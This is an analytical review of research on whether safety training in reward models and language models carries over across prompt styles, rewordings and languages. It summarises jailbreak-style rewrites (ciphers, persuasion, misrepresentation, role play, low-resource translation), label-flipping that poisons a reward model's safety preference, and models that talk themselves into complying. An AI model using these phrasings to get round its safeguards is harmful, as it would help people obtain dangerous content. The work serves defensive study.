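In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained DeBERTa, a small pretrained language model, to score how harmful a model's answers were. The training data came from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset, for which hired workers tried to draw harmful responses out of a model and then rated each conversation from 0 (no harm) to 4. The scorer also rated answers to everyday instructions as harmful, along with answers to safe questions about physical safety. The researchers attributed this to the training set, which contained only red-teaming questions. They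 trained a second scorer with 2,000 added examples, all rated 0, from OpenAssistant, a public collection of ordinary conversations with an assistant. The second scorer gave low scores to ordinary answers and still showed the same differences between safer and less safe models.

This finding is about narrow prompts, though the new examples also added new responses. The scorer was a regression model, which learns an absolute rating for each conversation. A pairwise reward model learns from comparisons, so prompt-level offsets cancel, as they don't in regression. The scorer may have learned to treat helpfulness as harm, or it may have rated unfamiliar conversations near the red-teaming average. A pairwise reward model could make the first mistake, but the second would add the same amount to both responses' scores and not change their ranking.

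Bai and colleagues trained pairwise reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on sets of 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix in steps of 10% from all helpfulness pairs to all red-teaming pairs. Models trained on only one kind of pair scored far below chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would have been right about half the time, so these models had learned preferences that were often the reverse of the correct ones for the other kind of pair. This is probably because workers seeking help preferred the response that did more of what they asked, while the reversed red-teaming labels favoured the response that did less.

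Larger models were less affected by an unbalanced mixture. When the researchers raised the weight on the red-teaming pairs from 1 to 10, the smallest model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost 1.5%. They suggest that a reward model may first classify a request as reasonable or harmful and then score the response accordingly, and that larger models are better at this. But even a capable model needs both kinds of request in its data to learn to treat them differently.

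The cross-test accuracies appear only as curves on a graph, but a later experiment with much smaller models gives comparable numbers. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's released data. They trained six language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on the helpful portion, the harmless portion and both together, using three random seeds for each combination. The single-portion models were right about 69–75% of the time on held-out pairs from their own portion. Tanwar and Atanasova then tested these models on comparisons between an answer and a refusal, where guessing would score 50%.

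| Training data | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | Dangerous requests, should refuse | Offensive requests, should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 95.8% | 99.0% |
| Helpful only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 18.7% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 41.6% | 87.0% |

A reward model that preferred every refusal would score 100% on the requests it should refuse and 0% on those it should answer. The harmless-only models come very close to those scores. They would have scored as excellent on an ordinary safety test containing only harmful requests.

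Training on both portions corrected much of the problem, but the resulting models still preferred a compliant answer for 58% of the dangerous requests. Helpfulness pairs make up about 73% of the combined data, which may have biased the models towards compliance. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, since the same models favoured refusal for 87% of the offensive requests.

The shortcut also affected comparisons that had nothing to do with refusing. On an easy set of everyday instructions, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the better answer and the much weaker Alpaca 7B wrote the worse one, the harmless-only models chose the better answer only 17.8% of the time. On four sets of trick comparisons, built so that the more attractive answer is wrong, they scored 64–74%, compared with 21–41% for the helpful-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova read the second result as evidence that harmlessness training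 makes a reward model more robust to superficially helpful answers. The first result suggests instead that the harmless-only models mark down any answer that looks helpful, which would raise their scores on the trick comparisons and lower them on ordinary ones.

To look for the neurons responsible, the researchers switched off the tenth of neurons in the harmless-only models that were most active on harmlessness data. Accuracy fell by 27 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts and rose by 27 points on its safe prompts. This looks like the removal of a general preference for refusals, but the intervention may have just damaged the models, since both figures also moved towards 50%. The behaviour in the table is therefore stronger evidence for the shortcut than the neuron experiment.

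Narrow prompts and biased responses both affect the results of these cross-tests. The harmless portion contains almost no requests that deserve a full answer. Chehbouni and colleagues found that its preferred responses are often evasive or confused. Adding more red-teaming prompts with the same kind of responses would therefore keep rewarding unhelpfulness.

### The pairs that carry the safety preference

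The evidence so far about what a reward model learned comes from how it ranks responses. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead examined reward models' internal activity. They trained reward models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset, WildGuardMix, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each feature will have a recognisable meaning. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time.

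To find the features that mattered for safety, the researchers added up each feature's activity over all preferred responses (h⁺) and all rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. A feature with a large positive s is much more active in preferred responses. That alone doesn't make it a safety feature, as an apology or a formatting habit could score just as highly. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rate the top features for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5, and kept the 32 that scored 5. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

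Even when a feature has a top rating, it can be unclear what the feature represents. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its score is +0.59, which by the formula means that it was more active in the preferred responses. The feature may respond to answers that discuss a harm in order to decline the request, in which case it would represent something closer to refusal than to harm.

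Shi and colleagues next used the 32 features to score every pair by how strongly the preferred response showed safe features and the rejected one showed unsafe features. They reversed the labels on the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models, and compared this method with two other ways of choosing which labels to reverse. The figures below are for the 1-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models.

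| Labels reversed | Pairs chosen by | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 5% | Random selection | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% | Difference in reward score | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% | Safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing 5% of labels at random had almost no effect on safety, while reversing the 5% with the strongest safety features lowered the safety score by more than 20 points and left chat performance intact. Reversing 0.5% of labels, roughly 510 pairs, lowered the safety score to 83.1. The larger model showed the same pattern, with its score falling from 94.9 to 75.1 when 5% of labels were reversed. A small share of the pairs therefore has a large influence on the safety preference, and a count of pairs per cell can fail to reveal this.

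The researchers also tried removing the pairs with the lowest safety scores, which often have doubtful labels. Removing 4% raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. These gains are much less convincing than the losses, because reversing 0.5% of labels at random, which should not help, also raised the smaller model's score by about a point.

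These results concern only biased responses, since the researchers changed labels or removed pairs and never tested an unfamiliar prompt style. They also didn't report which styles the influential pairs came from. If most of those pairs were direct English requests, the reward model's safety preference would depend on a narrower range of prompts than the full set of 102,000 pairs suggests.

### Wrong labels in a single domain

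A preference learned from a few prompts can spread well beyond them. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested this with deliberately wrong labels. Earlier work had shown that training a language model on narrow harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in two open 8-billion-parameter reward models already trained on 26 million curated pairs.

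They had one AI model write medical and financial questions, each with a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one that was about as long and as cautious. They then trained each reward model further on 1,000 pairs from one of the two domains, with the harmful answer marked as preferred. A different model wrote the 799 test pairs, which covered eight domains, so that success could not depend on the first model's writing habits.

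Before this training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer in the test. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs from the seven other domains, which included law, careers and home safety. After training on financial pairs, the figure was 97.3%. Standard tests showed little sign of this change, as the model's overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training.

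The effect weakened as the test moved away from requests for advice. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the medically trained reward model preferred the harmful response in 16.9% of pairs and the financially trained one in 36.9%. Scores on the safety section of RewardBench 2, which tests when to comply and when to refuse, fell from 96.3 to 85.3 and 89.8. The new preference spread easily between topics within the same style of exchange, but much less easily to other styles. If good preferences spread in the same way, correct labels on medical advice may help a lot with legal advice and less with a film script, but this experiment didn't test that.

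These results concern wrong labels, but the study's control condition also provides evidence about narrow training. It used 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred. None of these labels favoured harm, yet the average reward gap between sound and harmful answers shrank from 37.1 to 3.0. The spread of the gaps shrank by less, so the average gap fell from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3. After this training, the reward model preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs. Puri and Prakash suspect that the model learned a shortcut, because the polite answers and the harmful ones both tended to be vaguer and more reassuring.

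Measurements inside the model separate the effect of narrow training from that of the wrong labels. A reward model scores a response by measuring how far the model's internal state at the last token points along a fixed direction. In the original model, the states for sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart. Training on wrong labels reduced the angle to about 3.5°, and training on politeness reduced it almost as much, to about 4°. With the wrong labels, the harmful answers then moved slightly closer to the scoring direction than the sound ones, by 1.0° to 1.4°, which was enough to reverse the ranking. Most of the narrowing had happened by step 10 of 63, when the medically trained model still preferred the harmful answer in only 8.1% of pairs.

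The same pairs had a weaker effect on the language models that the reward models were built from. After DPO, the Llama model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability per token in 67–71% of test pairs, up from 25%. For the Qwen model, the share rose only from 22.5% to about 30%. Comparing probabilities differs from comparing reward scores, so these figures are only a rough guide to which kind of model is more vulnerable. Puri and Prakash also didn't train a policy on the altered reward models, so their results don't show how much of the preference for harm would reach a finished assistant.

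## Whether safety learned in one phrasing carries over to another

In Puri and Prakash's reward models, wrong preferences spread unevenly across prompt styles. If correct preferences spread as unevenly, developers need to know which phrasings a model treats alike and which need their own data. Most of the evidence comes from policies, because researchers usually test a model's answers rather than a reward model's scores for them.

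Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that safety training generalises less widely than ability does, which they call mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, and far more kinds of it. A model therefore learns to follow requests in ciphers, dialects and document formats that no safety example contains, and it may answer a harmful request in one of them as it would any other. If this is right, every style that a model can follow but that is missing from its safety data is a risk. A more hopeful view is that safety training teaches a model to recognise what the user is trying to do, so that it refuses a harmful request in any phrasing it understands. In that case, more examples in familiar styles might be enough.

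Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests adapted from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 317 more written by GPT-4. Rewritten versions drew on-topic answers to more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 red-teaming requests. The companies had used examples like those 32 to guide their safety training, so the models are unlikely to have failed because the content was unfamiliar.

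Unfamiliar phrasing is only part of the explanation. Some of the rewrites exploited competing objectives by setting the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. A model can fail on such a prompt even when its safety data cover the style well. The companies also kept their safety data private, so Wei and colleagues could only infer that the data contained no encoded requests.

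### Safety examples written as questions or as instructions

To isolate the effect of phrasing, an experiment has to keep the requests and answers the same and change only the wording. Bianchi and colleagues came close. They took 2,000 red-teaming questions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a safe answer to each, usually a refusal. They also had it turn each question into an instruction, so that a question about how to break into a house became an instruction to write a guide to breaking into one. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples were all questions, all instructions, or an even mix of the two.

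Models trained on safety questions alone followed harmful instructions more often than models trained on safety instructions. Training on a half-and-half mixture of the two also gave safer results than training on questions alone. Training on questions still reduced the average harm score to a low level, so much of the safety carried over.

The 20,000 general training examples may explain the rest of the gap, because they taught the model to comply with instructions. If every refusal in the data responds to a question, the model can learn to refuse harmful questions but follow all instructions, including harmful ones, much as the toy reward model could learn to prefer apologies. Writing half of the safety examples as instructions removes that shortcut. Anthropic's red-teaming data may have the same problem, since most of the prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues printed from it are questions.

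Bianchi and colleagues found that a model with no safety training gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but often complied when told to write an argument for that claim. This is evidence against assuming that a model will refuse to help promote a harmful idea just because it rejects the idea when asked directly.

The researchers built many of their test prompts by adding a fixed opening phrase, so the tests cover only a few of the ways to ask a question or give an order. The harm scores came from the scorer that rated some ordinary helpful answers as harmful, though this matters less when comparing answers to harmful instructions.

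### Refusal rates across writing styles

Xie and colleagues tested many more styles, but on finished models whose training data they did not control. They ran eight models on the 440 instructions in SORRY-Bench and on all 20 rewrites of each. For every style, they measured the fulfilment rate, the share of requests that received substantial help. On the original instructions, this rate ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 68% for OpenChat 3.5. The table gives the change from each model's original rate, in percentage points.

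| Style | Average change | Range across models | Models that became less safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | −34.1 | −68 to −16 | 0 of 8 |
| Question | −3.9 | −13 to +2 | 2 of 8 |
| Slang | +1.3 | −11 to +12 | 4 of 8 |
| Misspellings | +3.4 | −2 to +12 | 6 of 8 |
| Uncommon dialect | +5.0 | −4 to +14 | 5 of 8 |
| Role play | +11.3 | −4 to +30 | 6 of 8 |
| Technical terms | +13.5 | +8 to +19 | 8 of 8 |
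| Evidence-based persuasion | +26.9 | 0 to +52 | 7 of 8 |
| Misrepresentation | +44.5 | +22 to +66 | 8 of 8 |

Rewriting requests with slang, misspellings or dialect changed the results fairly little on average. This would be expected if models recognise intent, since these rewrites change how a request is written but leave its purpose clear. Phrasing requests as questions made six of the eight models safer, though three of those improved by only one point.

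Encoded requests appear safest mostly because the models could not read them and replied with nonsense, which counts as a refusal. GPT-4o, which was better at following complex instructions, had fulfilment rates 12 and 16 points higher in two of the four encodings than in plain English, but fulfilled no requests in another. This fits mismatched generalisation well, because the model became less safe where it had learned to read the text. Wei and colleagues had warned that larger models could widen the gap unless safety training also became broader. A low fulfilment rate in a style that a model can't read is therefore no evidence that a more capable successor will be safe in that style.

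Persuasion had the largest effect, but persuasive rewrites don't test phrasing alone, because they give the model a reason to comply and so change the apparent purpose of the request as well as its wording. Xie and colleagues also found the answers harder to judge, because some contained lists that looked helpful but did nothing to meet the request. Some of the increase may come from competing objectives, and adding more plainly worded refusals to the data might do little to reduce that part.

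*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, a 2024 paper, found that models were also vulnerable to related prompts produced with no adversarial aim.

Headline rates from tests of many styles can be misleading. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) reworded harmful prompts in 11 tones, such as fearful, polite and angry, and tested 16 models. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate for one small Llama model rose from 7.0% to 64.5%. But the HarmBench average across all 16 models was only 13.8% for the most successful tone and 2.3% for the least successful. The original wording averaged 10.4%, which was higher than eight of the 11 tones.

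In the headline rates, a prompt appears to count as successful if any of the tones worked. If each of 11 tones succeeded on 10% of prompts, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.9¹¹ = 69% of prompts. This combined rate is relevant to a determined user who keeps rewording a request. The rates for single tones are a better guide to whether a particular tone needs its own data, and by that measure most tones show little sign of needing it.

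### Styles that models learn from harmless requests

Even everyday styles, such as asking for a list, can weaken safety. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) took 2,134 harmful requests from seven safety tests and used GPT-4o to separate the harmful intent from the words around it, which they called the style pattern. They gave 36 models both the full request and the bare intent. The attack success rate was higher for the full request in 32 of them. The size of the increase did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

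Removing the style pattern may also make a request less clear. Some models may fail to help because a bare phrase naming a crime doesn't tell them what to do. In a more controlled test, the researchers added six fixed styles to 50 bare intents. Attack success rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points for lists, 3.5 for code, 5.1 for legal documents, 10.2 for poems, 13.4 for news stories and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. This test removes the quirks of the original wording, but it still compares a clear task with a bare phrase. Clarity is less likely to explain the large differences between the six styles, since all six tell the model to do something.

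Xiao and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate certain styles with harmless requests. They checked this on OLMo, a model family whose training data is public. Style patterns that raised attack success shared more word pairs with OLMo's instruction data than patterns that did not raise it. Models that attended more to style words than to the harmful intent also tended to show larger increases in attack success, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Researchers disagree about what attention weights reveal, so the overlap with training data is the more useful clue.

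Besides the risk from mismatched generalisation, a style can be risky because it is common in training, if nearly all the examples in that style are harmless. An auditor should therefore compare the numbers of harmless and harmful requests in each style. A style with ten harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones may be riskier than a style with ten of each.

To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless requests at a time. They phrased the same requests with their original varied wording, with the style removed, as requests for lists, or as requests for poems, and GPT-4o answered each version. Fine-tuning raised attack success in every case, as earlier studies had found, but most sharply when the harmful test prompts matched the style of the harmless training data. Varied wording caused the smallest overall increase, and mixing in requests with the style removed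 reduced the effect of matching.

The model had learned the general style as well as the exact words. After training on one way of asking for a list, it became less safe on harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. The effect was much smaller when the training and test prompts shared an opening word but not a style. People collecting data may therefore need only a few ways of asking for a list to represent the rest.

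### Adding safety examples in a matching style

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeStyle, which adds a small number of safety examples in the same style as the fine-tuning data. They used 50 safety examples alongside 10,000 harmless requests because they found that adding more improved safety further but made the model learn the style less well. The safety examples came from instructions that Bianchi and colleagues had written. The table shows the change in attack success from before fine-tuning, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests in the style of its fine-tuning data.

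| Fine-tuning style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |

Safety examples in varied styles removed most of the damage, and for lists they worked about as well as matching examples. Matching mattered most in practice for poems and legal documents, where varied examples left the model clearly less safe than it was before fine-tuning. For Shakespearean English, matching examples repaired a weakness the model had before fine-tuning.

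Results differed between two other models. After fine-tuning on legal documents, attack success for Qwen 2.5 3B rose by 44.5 points with varied safety examples but fell by 6.4 points with matching ones. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose by only 5.8 points with varied examples. A developer therefore can't assume that the styles that need matching data in one model will also need it in another.

Matching the safety examples to the fine-tuning data mattered much less when that data was varied. On Dolly, a public collection of 15,000 instructions, fine-tuning Llama without safety examples raised attack success by 41.6 points. Attack success instead fell by 3.7 points with varied safety examples, and by 4.5 with examples matched to common patterns in the data. The case for style-specific safety data is therefore strongest when one style dominates the harmless examples, as it might in a model for drafting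 legal documents.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the protection reached styles absent from the fine-tuning data. When they trained Llama on legal documents without safety examples, average attack success across the six styles rose by 56.3 points. It fell by 1.5 points when they included safety examples phrased as requests for legal documents, and by 0.9 points when the safety examples were in varied styles. This is some of the best evidence that safety can spread across phrasings, but it gives little reason to think that matching the safety examples to the fine-tuning style protects unseen styles better than varying them.

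Adding matching safety examples made Llama only slightly less useful on ordinary requests. On harmless requests for legal documents, its win rate against GPT-4o's answers rose by 16.4 points with these examples, compared with 19.7 points without any safety examples. Because these were everyday requests, the test would probably miss a tendency to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

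### Models that reason about a written policy

If a model fails on a new style because it learned a shortcut from examples, teaching it the rule itself might help. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an attempt to do this with o1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave a model each prompt with the relevant parts of OpenAI's safety policy and collected reasoning that referred to the policy. OpenAI removed the policy text from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the results, so that it had to recall the policy. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the policy.

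OpenAI's main example is a request in a simple cipher. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, works out that the user wants help evading the police, recalls the policy and refuses. A model that recognises intent should respond this way, and Wei and colleagues had found this kind of style dangerous. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o at both refusing disguised harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to safety scenarios unlike those in training, but its announcement doesn't break the results down by style.

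A single example can't show how often this happens. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi points out that the attacks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models without this kind of training. Attackers may find phrasings that mislead the reasoning itself. The 2026 paper *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* found that models trained with the method can also keep unsafe behaviour they had before that training.

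*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* offers a different reason for optimism. When its researchers drew several answers to each disguised harmful request and kept the best one (best-of-N selection), safety improved considerably as the number of answers grew. The paper concludes that models already have the knowledge to refuse, but that ordinary refusal training teaches superficial shortcuts and fails to bring this knowledge out in unfamiliar styles. Training models to reason from safety guidelines then improved results on unseen attacks. This improvement is stronger evidence than the best-of-N result, since drawing more answers raises the chance of finding a safe one even if the model has not understood the request.

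However, recognising harm doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 families after training on reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and code. Many still recognised that a request was harmful but then generated reasons to comply, for instance that the user was curious or writing fiction, which supplied the harmless framing a user would otherwise have to write. One model had been trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers found none of the common excuses in that data.

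Xiao and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on a reasoning model that DeepSeek had built from Llama 8B. Without safety examples, fine-tuning on news stories raised the success rate of attacks on this model by 6.3 points, and fine-tuning on legal documents raised it by 1.3. Both increases were far smaller than in the ordinary Llama model. Reasoning may have protected the model, or it may have had less room to become worse because it already answered many harmful requests. We can't tell from these increases alone, since they don't include each model's rate before fine-tuning.

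GPT-4o, o1 and the open models in these experiments are no longer the most capable, so their failure rates show where gaps can arise but are a poor guide to how often current models fail. More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) finds that safety still carries over unevenly from English to other languages. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that a model can resist several kinds of disguise separately but fail when they are combined, so an auditor who finds good results for role play and for slang should still test slang within role play.

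### What policy results imply for reward models

Bianchi et al. and Xiao et al. fine-tuned policies to imitate answers and used no preference pairs. The models in SORRY-Bench had been trained in various ways, so their refusal rates don't isolate the effect of any reward model. These studies are good evidence about how policies respond to style, but only indirect evidence about reward models.

A reward model could learn the same shortcut from preference pairs. Suppose it has learned from plainly worded harmful requests to score a refusal h points above compliance, and from harmless requests for lists to add s points to any response that supplies the list. If the two effects add up, the refusal's lead over compliance on a harmful list request is h − s. With h = 3 and s = 1, the lead is 2, and the reward model predicts that judges will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. With s = 4, the lead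 is −1, and the prediction falls to 27%. Adding pairs in which judges reject harmful lists would correct this, and training adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly. A small number might therefore have a large effect, as 50 examples did for Xiao and colleagues, but their experiment didn't test this.

Prompt style may also matter less for a reward model than for a policy, because a reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to detect the harm in an encoded request before it writes an answer, whereas a reward model can detect it in the answer itself if the answer is in plain English. This advantage shrinks when the response takes on the prompt's style, as it does with poems and film scripts. The reward model then has to detect harm in an unfamiliar kind of text, and LeVine and colleagues found that, at least for summaries, unfamiliar responses lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar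 prompts did.

To find out which of these effects is stronger, a tester has to reword the prompts and compare the reward model's own scores for safe and harmful responses. The policy's attack success rate isn't enough, because it also depends on how the policy was trained. A policy may comply with harmful requests for poems because its training included none, even if the reward model would have scored the responses correctly. Or supervised fine-tuning may lead it to refuse them even though the reward model scores the harmful poem above a refusal. In that case, adding poem requests to policy optimisation would make the policy less safe.

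## Whether safety preferences carry over to other languages

Translating a request changes every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a severe test of whether a safety preference depends on wording. Translation also matters in practice because most open preference datasets are almost entirely in English. Researchers call languages with a lot of available training text, such as English and Chinese, high-resource, and those with very little, such as Hausa and Igbo, low-resource.

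Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested GPT-4 on translated harmful requests. At most 2% of its relevant answers were harmful in nine high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in nine low-resource languages. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's training data private, so the researchers then trained a smaller model, which let them measure the reward model and the policy on the same languages.

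### From translated pairs to a trained policy

The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They translated the English data into nine other languages with the translation model NLLB-1.3B. Five of the ten languages are high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five are low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They fine-tuned the model on safe answers in all ten languages, trained one reward model on the preference pairs in all ten, and ran PPO from the fine-tuned model.

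The reward model ranked 63.3% of pairs correctly in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones, where it did no better than chance. An extra training technique meant to strengthen reward models raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

To test the policy, the researchers translated harmful requests into each language and the answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. They reported two measures:

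harmful rate = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate = 1 − irrelevant / all answers

| Model | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before fine-tuning | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| After PPO | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
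| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

From the original model to the end of PPO, the harmful rate fell by 11.4 points in the high-resource languages and by 2.4 in the low-resource ones. (The paper prints the first difference as 14.4, apparently because it subtracted from the low-resource starting value of 80.4%.)

PPO started from the fine-tuned model, not the original one, and raised the harmful rate by 8.6 points in the high-resource languages and 7.4 in the low-resource ones. The difference between the two groups was 13.2 points before PPO and 12.0 after it. That difference therefore came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward model, and doesn't show that the reward model works in some languages and fails in others.

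The reward model's chance-level accuracy therefore can't explain why low-resource languages did worse in this experiment. It may explain why PPO didn't close the gap, since an uninformative reward doesn't train the policy to be safer. The rise in harm suggests that the reward model was unreliable in high-resource languages too. This is plausible because many of the preferred responses in the harmless portion of Anthropic's preference data are harmful.

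The harmful rate also leaves out most of the answers, which were irrelevant. Multiplying the averages gives rough shares of all requests. After PPO, the policy gave harmful answers to about 22% of requests in high-resource languages and 18% in low-resource ones, and harmless answers to about 11% and 5%. As with Morse code, some of the apparent safety comes from the policy failing to understand requests.

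### Whether pretraining is the bottleneck

Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem probably originates in pretraining, where the model sees little text in low-resource languages. They reason by elimination. The original model was about equally harmful in both groups, and the fine-tuning data were balanced across languages, yet a large difference appeared after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help, even in that language.

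Each language had the same amount of data, but the quality probably varied. A fairly small translation model produced all the non-English pairs, and it probably made more mistakes in Kamba than in Spanish. If a translation loses the difference between a refusal and a robbery plan, a reward model can't learn from the pair, however well it knows the language. Either poor pretraining or poor translation could therefore explain accuracy near 50%. Translation errors could also have distorted the test, because the same model translated its requests and answers. The researchers acknowledge this noise and had no budget for a high-quality human evaluation.

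The paper tested its explanation directly using ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. After the same supervised fine-tuning, ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in low-resource languages, compared with 70.6% for Llama 2, and 55.0% in high-resource languages, compared with 57.4%. Both rates are 2.4 points lower, so the gap between the two groups is still 13.2 points. If a shortage of low-resource text caused the gap, adding such text should have helped the low-resource languages more. The extra pretraining may have been too small or poorly matched to the five languages, but the result is weak support for the paper's conclusion.

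Translated preference pairs can also work better than they did here. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF into six languages with Google Translate and trained the newer Llama 3.1 8B on all 700 pairs with DPO. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 40.1% to 8.8% in Bengali and from 48.6% to 18.2% in Swahili. On another, it fell from 49.5% to 22.9% in Bengali but hardly changed in Swahili (37.8% to 37.1%).

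Llama 3.1 8B had already been through Meta's safety training, so the new pairs may have extended a preference it already had rather than taught it a new one. The result is still evidence against the claim that preference data can't improve safety in low-resource languages. Both studies are consistent with the weaker claim that pretraining limits how much a model can learn from each translated pair.

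### English training that reduces toxicity elsewhere

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) report a much more hopeful result in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same text. They then gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages, drew 25 short continuations of each, and scored them with the Perspective API. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Llama 3's smaller fall may be due to the tuning method, which trained less than 2% as many parameters as the model has.

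To find out why English training had this effect, the researchers looked for neurons in mGPT that promote toxic words and found 36 out of 196,608. Some of these promote related words in several languages, and as a group they are active after toxic openings in many languages. DPO on English pairs reduced their activity in all 17 languages. Turning down the same 36 neurons without DPO reduced average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032, which is good evidence that these neurons cause much of the toxicity.

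Toxicity fell most in languages that mGPT represents in much the same way as English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by checking how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's internal activity. Matching accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. The reduction was largest in Spanish, German and other close relatives of English, and smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. mGPT was trained on less text in these four languages than in the others. This supports the pretraining explanation better than the ALMA result does, but the study couldn't test low-resource languages because the Perspective API doesn't cover any.

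### Why refusals may transfer less well

Li and colleagues point out that their result is the opposite of what earlier studies found for harmful requests. One likely reason is that toxicity depends mostly on the words a model writes. Training can make toxic words less probable after any prompt, without the model learning to tell prompts apart. To refuse correctly, however, the model has to understand whether a request is harmful, and a robbery plan may not contain any offensive words.

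The tests also differ in how they score nonsense. Garbled text is rarely toxic, so a model that becomes less fluent can seem safer. mGPT did become somewhat less fluent after DPO. Shen and colleagues exclude irrelevant answers from the harmful rate. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as failed only if the model gives a meaningful refusal, so irrelevant answers make a model look less safe under this rule. Some of the disagreement between toxicity and refusal studies may therefore come from these differences in scoring.

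It's less likely that each language has its own mechanism for refusing. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with altered versions that lack a single internal direction associated with refusal. On harmful requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the original Gemma 3 27B gave unsafe answers 3–8% of the time and the altered version 82–85%, so removing one direction disabled refusals about equally in all six languages. If low-resource languages share this mechanism, models probably fail earlier, by not recognising that a request is harmful. English preference data could then teach a model to refuse in any language, but only when it understands the request well enough.

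### Reusing an English reward model

A developer with no preference data in a language can train the reward model in English and use it to score responses in the other language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tried this for summaries in six languages and conversation in three. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in up to about 70% of comparisons.

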